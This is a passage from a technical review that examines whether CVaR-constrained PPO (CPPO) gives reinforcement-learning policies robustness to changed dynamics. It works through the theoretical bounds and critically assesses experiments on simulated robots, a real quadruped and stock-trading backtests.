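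The bound is also the same for a mass change of 1% and one of 100%. Ying and colleagues write that larger mass changes caused larger losses, and that this agrees with Theorem 1. The observation is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem in a deterministic simulator.

The bounds are loose partly because of how such proofs count errors. Lobel and Parr show that the original simulation lemma in effect lets the model misplace more probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. Their own bound avoids this and is exact in the worst case. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum return is 100. At $\tau = 0.01$, their bound allows a loss of 49.7, while the original lemma allows 99. At $\tau = 1$, the figures are 99 and 9,900, so even the tighter bound offers no protection.

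A different measure of distance would help more. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, and the changed dynamics move the next state by at most $w$, the exact formula for the change in return gives

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\,w.$$

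This bound shrinks as the mass change gets smaller. It also depends on how steeply the value falls near dangerous states, which a tail constraint doesn't directly control either.

### The dual form of CVaR

The other argument does not involve state values. CVaR has an equivalent definition, its dual form, as a worst-case average:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}[w(\xi)\,C(\xi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w(\xi) \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[w(\xi)] = 1.$$

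Suppose an adversary can make any episode up to $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as likely, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary does the most harm by giving episodes in the tail the maximum weight and all others zero, which makes the expected outcome equal to the tail average. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) interpret these weights as errors in the agent's model of its environment in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*.

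The threshold formula gives a direct proof of the guarantee. Let $P(\xi)$ be the probability of an episode in training and $\hat P(\xi)$ its probability after the change. The policy's action probabilities cancel in the ratio $\hat P(\xi)/P(\xi)$, which leaves the product of the ratios for each transition. Suppose this product is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ for every episode. A cost never exceeds $\eta + (C-\eta)^+$, so for any threshold $\eta$,

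$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] \;\le\; \eta + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]}{1-\alpha} = G(\eta).$$

The second step bounds each new probability by $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the old one. Choosing the $\eta$ that minimizes $G$ gives $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)$.

Under these conditions, a policy with $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ in training has an average cost of at most $d$ after the change. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the erratic policy's disaster rate can rise from 5% to 50%. Its average cost is then $0.5 \cdot 5 + 0.5 \cdot 105 = 55$, which equals its CVaR. The steady policy's average cost can rise only to 12.

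The proof holds for any threshold $\eta$, so with exact expectations a lagging $\eta$ weakens the guarantee but does not invalidate it. The guarantee depends only on the finished policy's CVaR, so a policy trained with ordinary PPO would have the same protection if its CVaR were as low. CPPO's moving limit does not bound the finished policy's CVaR, so an engineer would have to measure it.

Chow and colleagues state that CVaR equals the worst average cost under changed transitions, but the guarantee only requires CVaR to be at least that large. CVaR may overstate the harm when a policy picks actions at random, because the worst reweighting might require unlucky actions as well as unlucky transitions, and changed dynamics cannot alter the policy's choices in a given state.

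The same paper proposed an algorithm for finding CVaR-optimal policies by splitting the dual form into steps. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this approach can return a suboptimal policy however finely it divides the risk levels. Godbout and Durand (2025) traced the failure in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* to stepwise reweightings that don't combine into one consistent reweighting of whole episodes. Neither result affects the inequality above, which holds for any fixed policy, and CPPO does not use that algorithm.

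### How far a factor of ten goes

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the changed dynamics may make an episode at most 10 times as likely. This is a budget for the whole episode. An environment can spend it on one transition that becomes ten times as likely, or spread it over many. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, it allows each transition a ratio of only

$$10^{1/1000} \approx 1.0023.$$

A transition's probability could then rise from 50% to about 50.1%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.99 increases the budget to 100 per episode, but if the budget is split evenly across steps, each step's share rises only to 1.0046.

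Small persistent changes therefore use up the budget quickly. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each of 1,000 steps, independently of the other steps, and that chance rises to 1.5%. Each episode with 18 or more slips then becomes more than ten times as likely, and about a quarter of episodes under the new conditions have that many.

Sensor noise has the same effect by changing the policy's actions. Suppose again that a policy draws each action from a normal distribution, and that false observations shift the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation at every step. After 1,000 steps, the median likelihood ratio of the disturbed episodes is about 150, and the ratio exceeds 10 in about 80% of them.

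Exceeding the budget does not make the guarantee disappear at once. If a fraction $p$ of the episodes after the change exceed it, and no episode costs more than $C_{\max}$, the proof still gives

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] \;\le\; G(\eta) + p\,(C_{\max}-\eta)^+.$$

If the largest possible excess is 100, the bound rises by 1 when $p = 0.01$ and by 80 when $p = 0.8$. An increase of 80 will usually make the bound useless.

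A limit on average cost after the change is also weaker than a limit on CVaR after the change. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) shows how to guarantee the stronger limit by training at a stricter level. If the change can make any episode up to $K$ times as likely, the tail fraction in training has to be $(1-\alpha)/K$ instead of $1-\alpha$. For example, if episodes may become twice as likely, the agent must limit the CVaR of the worst 5% in training to guarantee a limit on the CVaR of the worst 10% after the change.

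This formula is safe only if $K$ limits the ratio for the whole episode, but Ni and Lai apply it to a limit of $K$ on each transition. These limits multiply over an episode, so with $K = 1.01$ and 1,000 steps, the ratio for the whole episode can reach about 21,000.

### Outcomes that never occurred in training

Godbout and Durand point out that the weights multiply existing probabilities, so a reweighting can make a rare event common but has no effect on an event with zero probability. On the slippery path, the policy that stays in the pit has a training CVaR of −100, yet its average cost becomes −50.3. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because slipping had zero probability in training, so its likelihood ratio is infinite.

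The guarantee does apply at $\alpha = 0.9$ if the robot already slips in training with probability 0.1% per step and the change raises this tenfold, to 1%. This policy can slip only once per episode, so the change makes no episode more than ten times as likely. In training, the policy averages a return of 91, and the worst tenth of its episodes average 38. After the change, it averages 50.3, which is above 38, as the guarantee requires.

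The same change exceeds the budget for the policy that climbs out, even though it barely lowers that policy's return. The policy can slip repeatedly, and the change makes a 1,000-step episode with ten slips more than a million times as likely, so the guarantee no longer covers the policy. This happens because the budget measures how unlikely an episode would have been in training, regardless of how much harm it does.

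The guarantee does not cover a heavier robot in a deterministic simulator, for the same reason that Theorem 1 fails there. If training used only one mass, any transition that changes with the heavier robot had probability zero during training. The dual form therefore gives no bound for CPPO's mass tests.

Randomizing the simulator can extend the guarantee to such changes in dynamics. Suppose each training episode draws the robot's mass at random, and 10% of episodes use a heavy robot. If only heavy robots are deployed, those episodes become ten times as likely. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the heavy robot's average cost is then at most the training CVaR, even though it moves differently at every step. The ratio stays at 10 because the simulator draws the mass only once per episode.

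Zeng and Dixit randomize the gain of the robot's joints between 22 and 27 during training. If each episode draws one gain uniformly, the guarantee at $\alpha = 0.9$ covers a robot whose gain always falls within some band of width 0.5 inside that range, but not a robot with a gain of 30.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) starts from the dual form but generates bad episodes instead of waiting for them to occur. A generative model learns to produce episodes, and a guidance term steers it towards low returns. Some of these episodes may come from regions the agent has not explored, which could prepare it for outcomes it has never met. The CVaR identity does not cover such outcomes, so protection against them depends on how realistic the generated episodes are.

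### The surrogate defence

Defenders of CPPO can reply that Theorems 1 to 3 were meant only to motivate its objective. Zeng and Dixit call the CVaR of the return a "surrogate" for the value of the worst state, and the original paper describes "loosening" the minimum. On this reading, a policy that avoids disasters in training probably keeps some distance from dangerous states, which also helps when the dynamics change.

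An experiment by Chow and colleagues makes this plausible. They trained agents to cross a grid with 80 obstacles, then tested them on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. An agent that minimized average cost failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, while one trained on the worst 11% of outcomes failed in 5. The second agent's successful routes had only about 4% higher cost. The dual form does not guarantee this result, because some collisions on the new maps were impossible on the old one. The second agent presumably did well because it kept further from obstacles.

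If CVaR is only a surrogate, however, meeting the constraint implies no bound on the loss of return under changed dynamics, and robustness is a hypothesis that experiments must test. Zeng and Dixit also make the stronger claim that earlier work on CVaR constraints showed "safety guarantees in perturbed environments". Theorems 1 to 3 do not establish such guarantees, and the dual form establishes them only within its budget. Zeng and Dixit's formulation places the constraint in the unknown environment, but they have no samples from it, so they use samples from the training environment, which assumes the robustness in question.

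Whether the surrogate works depends on how closely failures under the new dynamics resemble rare failures in training. Penalizing a light robot's rare falls should help a heavier robot that falls in the same way, but the hinge cannot penalize a kind of failure that never occurs in training.

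## What experiments under changed conditions found

Robustness experiments test a trained policy, without further learning, in an altered version of its training environment. Ying and colleagues ran the first such tests of CPPO in 2022. Later groups used CPPO as a baseline, put a modified version on a real robot, and tried the method on stock trading. The results are mixed, and the best evidence for a tail penalty comes from the modified version.

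### CPPO's first tests

Ying and colleagues tested their trained policies on the five simulated robots, changing one thing at a time. For every robot except Ant, they listed a default body mass and tested the policies at lighter and heavier masses. They also added Gaussian noise of varying size to the robot's observations. In a third test, they attacked the observations with the fast gradient sign method, which uses a network's gradient to shift each observation slightly in a harmful direction, and recomputed the attack at every step.

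The paper presents the results as curves of average return, without a table of numbers. The last column below lists the robots on which CPPO did especially well, according to the paper's text. CPPO's lead is the percentage by which its average return exceeded PPO's in the unaltered simulator.

| Robot | CPPO's lead | Changes with a highlighted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 50% | mass, noise, attack |
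| Hopper | 15% | mass, noise, attack |
| HalfCheetah | 13% | attack |
| Walker2d | 8% | none |
| Ant | 4% | none |

CPPO did best under disturbance on the robots where it already had the largest lead. One would expect this pattern if the constraint did nothing for robustness and CPPO simply started from a better policy. For example, if a heavier body reduced every Hopper policy's return by 40%, PPO would drop from 2,726 to about 1,640 and CPPO from 3,145 to about 1,890. CPPO's curve would stay on top at every mass even though both methods were equally fragile and CPPO lost more return in absolute terms.

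The paper also uses two different standards for robustness. It calls the two weak baselines, the plain policy gradient (VPG) and PG-CMDP, robust because their returns drop little after the change, but it calls CPPO robust because its return after the change is higher. VPG's average return on Ant was only 12.8, so it had almost no return to lose.

PG-CMDP is a neural-network version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm, and comparing it with VPG gives a second test of how a CVaR constraint affects training. Its average return is close to VPG's on most robots (929 against 897 on HalfCheetah, for example). On Hopper, the spread across seeds fell from 210 for VPG to 21 for PG-CMDP, and from 886 for PPO to 158 for CPPO. On Swimmer, the spread rose in both pairs. The constraint may well make training on Hopper more consistent, but CVaR measures variation between episodes, not between training runs.

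The experiments don't show which part of CPPO is responsible for its results, because Ying and colleagues did not test a version with a frozen threshold or a fixed limit. None of their baselines was designed for changed dynamics either. Domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics during training, would have been a natural baseline.

### An outside comparison

Foffano and colleagues included CPPO as a baseline for their diffusion-based method, AD-RRL. They trained every agent for 1.5 million steps, with five runs per method. They then varied mass, friction and gravity on Hopper and HalfCheetah, mass and friction on a walking robot, motor strength on a reaching arm, and masses and gravity on a pole-balancing task.

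The lead CPPO had over PPO in the unaltered simulator mostly disappeared when conditions changed. The table gives CPPO's average return minus PPO's, with the standard error of the difference calculated from the published spreads.

| Task | Ying and colleagues | Foffano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +419 ± 285 | −403 ± 525 |
| HalfCheetah | +435 ± 464 | −235 ± 691 |
| Walker | +248 ± 362 | +270 ± 619 |
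| Reacher | not tested | −0.89 ± 0.65 |
| Inverted pendulum | not tested | −20 ± 20 |

None of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. The second comparison is also confounded, because the CPPO code came from its authors' repository and the PPO code from Stable-Baselines3, a separate and well-tuned library. Ying and colleagues built both methods on the same codebase, so their comparison avoids this confound.

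Under changed physics, AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most tests. Foffano and colleagues found PPO "surprisingly stable" and attributed this to the library's tuning, but they made no such remark about CPPO. If implementation quality can make an ordinary algorithm look robust, a small advantage for CPPO over PPO is weak evidence that CPPO is more robust unless the two share their code and settings.

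When Foffano and colleagues trained the model-free baselines for 3 million steps instead of 1.5 million, some became less robust, including PPO with domain randomization on Hopper and the walker. They attribute this to overfitting to the training simulator. Comparisons of robustness therefore have to control for both training length and performance.

### Eight altered simulations

Zeng and Dixit trained their clipped and bootstrapped variant of CPPO on a simulated four-legged robot, with tails of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. They compared these policies with PPO in eight altered environments, using 10 seeds per method and 1,000 parallel simulations per policy.

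| Change | Details | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | accumulating noise in measured velocity | 5% tail, nearly twice PPO |
| Delay | joint commands arrive 0.05 s late | 5% tail, nearly twice PPO |
| Rough ground | height differences up to 10 cm | smaller tails better |
| Pushes | random change of velocity every 5 s | smaller tails better |
| Friction | static friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | 25% tail |
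| Jitter | old observations replace new ones 60% of the time | 25% tail |
| Joint gain | random between 10 and 50 | PPO |
| Incline | 20-degree slope | PPO |

The mean and the tail return both nearly doubled, but only in the first two environments. The abstract describes this as the result for unseen environments in general.

This is better evidence than the original CPPO tests because the gains do not seem to come from policies that already outperformed PPO before conditions changed. During training, the policy with a 25% tail reached about the same average return as PPO. The policy with a 5% tail was slower than PPO on flat ground, at least on the real robot, but did far better in simulation with sensor drift and delay. In the first four environments, returns also rose steadily as the tail got smaller, which would be unlikely if the penalty had no effect.

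PPO's wins in the gain and incline tests are harder to explain. Zeng and Dixit describe these tests as the closest to the training conditions, but the gain range was eight times as wide as the training range of 22 to 27, and a 20-degree slope is a large change from the flat ground used in training. A simpler explanation is that caution helps with some disturbances and hurts with others. A robot that takes short, careful steps may cope with a late command but push too weakly to climb.

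If the penalty works by making the robot walk slowly, ordinary PPO with a lower target speed or a stronger penalty on fast movement might do just as well. The test did not include either control. It also limited the effect of a fall, because the simulator reset every robot after 100 steps. Longer episodes would penalize falls more and might change the ranking.

Zeng and Dixit compared CPPO only during training, not in these tests. They measured the gains for a tail penalty combined with their particular policy step, and did not test how much the learned threshold contributed.

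### A real robot on a ramp and on grass

Zeng and Dixit then tested three policies on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The robot walked on flat ground, crossed a ramp, and walked on turf that hid soft cones 11 cm high. A trial on turf succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. All three policies succeeded every time on flat ground.

| Policy | Ramp success | Grass success | Reward per second: flat | Ramp | Grass |
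|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% tail | 55% | 85% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 25% tail | 70% | 60% | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.09 |

Both tail policies succeeded more often than PPO on both surfaces, and each was the best policy on one of them. At full speed, the robot running the policy with a 5% tail sometimes stopped advancing on the ramp or when a cone trapped its foot. With PPO, the robot moved faster and lost its balance more often.

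Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and surface, but most of these percentages cannot come from 15 trials, though all of them would fit 20. Eight successes would be 53% and nine would be 60%, so 55% is impossible, as are 30%, 70% and 85%. Rounding to the nearest 5% doesn't explain the figures either, because 10 successes would become 65% and 11 would become 75%, so no result would round to 70%.

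With 20 trials per policy, the largest gap on the ramp is 14 successes against 6. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. For the largest gap on grass, 17 against 11, the probability is about 8%. With 15 trials per policy, the probability for the ramp could be from 3% to 14%, depending on which counts the reported success percentages represent. These probabilities are not adjusted for choosing the largest gap after seeing the data.

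A larger limitation is that the robot tests may have used only one trained policy per method, since Zeng and Dixit refer to "the PPO policy" and do not report testing several seeds on the robot. If so, more trials would give better estimates for those three policies but not for the training methods. On Hopper, the standard deviation of PPO's final returns was almost a third of their mean, so a single run can easily be unrepresentative.

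Whether the tail policies are more robust also depends on how one measures robustness. Compared with flat ground, PPO's reward rate fell by 13% on the ramp and 19% on grass. The 5% tail policy's reward rate fell by 10% and 4%, while the 25% tail policy's rose by 1% on the ramp and fell by 13% on grass. The tail policies did better by this measure, but rewards varied so much between trials that the differences on the ramp could easily be due to chance.

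Zeng and Dixit also let the robot choose among the three policies by trial and error, using a bandit algorithm that favours whichever policy might have the highest average reward. On grass, the robot soon stopped choosing the 5% tail policy, even though it had succeeded most often. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that choosing a policy by its training reward ignores the risk of failure.

### A trading backtest

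The CVaR constraint is borrowed from finance, so stock trading seems a natural use for it. In *FinRL-DeepSeek*, Benhenda (2025) trained PPO and CPPO agents to trade Nasdaq-100 stocks and tested them on later data, when the market had changed. Some versions also used signals that a language model drew from financial news.

After 2 million training steps, CPPO's realized CVaR was −0.0439 and PPO's was −0.0394. These are returns, so CPPO had larger tail losses despite its CVaR constraint. CPPO also had a lower information ratio, which measures how consistently an agent beats the index, at −0.0148 compared with PPO's 0.0100.

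The gap between PPO's and CPPO's CVaR is probably noise. Benhenda shows two long runs but tabulates these metrics for only one. The versions with news signals give a rough idea of how much the results vary. PPO's CVaR was −0.0459 with a signal that changed its actions by at most 1%, and −0.0375 with one that changed them by at most 0.1%. Such small adjustments should barely matter, yet these two figures differ by almost twice the gap between PPO and CPPO. In an earlier test with 400,000 steps, Benhenda found PPO more volatile than CPPO.

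This may also not have been a fair test of the constraint. Benhenda describes a confidence level of 0.05 as covering the worst 5%, but the formula divides by $1-\alpha$, so taken literally it would average the worst 95% of episodes and hardly differ from an ordinary average. A CVaR of about −4% also looks like a statistic of daily returns, whereas CPPO constrains the total return over an episode.

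If each training episode replays the same price history, as backtests usually do, episodes differ only through the agent's own random choices. The worst episodes are then the ones where those choices turned out badly, and penalizing them does not teach the agent about crashes that are not in the data. There would also be few such episodes. Six years contain about 1,510 trading days, so a batch of 20,000 steps holds about 13 full passes, and the worst 5% amounts to less than one episode.

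Zha and Liu (2025), in *A New DAPO Algorithm for Stock Trading*, later used the published results of CPPO with news signals as their benchmark. Their own agent, which has no CVaR constraint, earned a higher return (230% against about 215%) but had a worse CVaR (−5.64% against −4.37%). One would expect this trade-off from a tail constraint, but the two systems differ in almost everything else, and the study does not compare plain CPPO with PPO.

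### Recent work with related baselines

The name CPPO can refer to different programs. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) compare their method with their own "CPPO", a PPO variant that gives extra weight to sampled high-cost episodes. They describe this as a controlled comparison rather than a reproduction of published results. Across their 175 runs, they also train and evaluate every method under the same cost rule, which combines a small cost for large actions with an occasional spike, so the runs test how well a method controls tail cost in the conditions it was trained in.

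Kim and Sreenath (2026) test changed dynamics in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. They include EPOpt, a method related to CPPO, but not CPPO itself. EPOpt trains on the worst outcomes across simulators with different physics, so its tail includes outcomes caused by heavy or slippery robots as well as by bad luck. In one task, a drone had to carry a load on a cable along a set path. The test used a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances than training.

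| Method | Tracking error, training range (cm) | Outside the range (cm) | Increase (cm) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 10.7 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 4.8 | 16% |
| RAPO (their method) | 7.6 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 0% |

EPOpt had the largest error of the four methods under familiar conditions, but its error grew less than half as much as PPO's when conditions changed. Randomizing the physics without focusing on the tail gave much of the same benefit and slightly fewer crashes. The errors cover only flights that did not crash, which favors PPO most. The 12% and 16% crash rates are also impossible with the stated 20 episodes. The results fit the dual-form argument for randomizing the simulator.

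### A test that would isolate the effect

To find out whether CPPO's constraint itself makes policies more robust, an experiment has to compare policies that are equally good before the change. The natural measure is the relative loss,

$$\ell(\pi) = \frac{J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)}{J(\pi)},$$

where $J$ is the average return in the training environment and $\hat J$ the average return after the change. This works only for returns well above zero, and it cannot stand alone, because a useless policy can have a loss of zero. The experimenter should therefore save each policy regularly during training and compare versions with about the same $J$, say 2,700 on Hopper. Since longer training can itself reduce robustness, the number of training steps has to appear next to each result.

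The limit $d$ should be fixed before training. CPPO's limit moves during training, so two experiments of different lengths would in effect test different methods. A pilot run of PPO would give the average return of ordinary policies over their worst tenth of episodes, and $d$ could then require that average to be 10% higher.

Four versions with the same code, network and clipping would separate the parts of the method:

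| Version | Threshold | Expected loss if the tail penalty works |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | high |
| Learned threshold | moves after every batch | low |
| Frozen at a quantile | final quantile from a finished run | low |
| Frozen below every cost | never moves | high |

Only the version with the learned threshold would adapt the multiplier. The two frozen versions would replay its recorded multiplier values, so that only the threshold differs. The version with $\eta$ frozen below every cost is a useful control because CPPO's cost is the negated return, so the penalty only multiplies the ordinary objective by $1+\lambda/(1-\alpha)$. If this control were as robust as the learned version, the benefit would come from larger updates and have nothing to do with bad episodes. If the version frozen at a quantile did as well as the learned one, the tail penalty would matter, but learning the threshold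 would be only a convenience. The exceedance check would confirm that the hinge was active.

The changes in physics should also be fixed in advance. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its mass and friction settings from an earlier paper to avoid choosing ones that favour its own method. Kim and Sreenath vary mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values, which shows where each method starts to fail. Running the experiment twice, once with a fixed mass in training and once with a random one, would help explain any benefit. The dual form implies protection only when the mass is random in training. A benefit with the fixed mass would instead suggest that the penalty keeps robots away from dangerous states.

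Ten seeds would probably be too few. If the relative loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, ten seeds per version are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 36 seeds per version. This is feasible, because Foffano and colleagues report that a PPO or CPPO run takes about half an hour on a laptop. Running 36 seeds for each of the four versions would therefore take about three days per robot.
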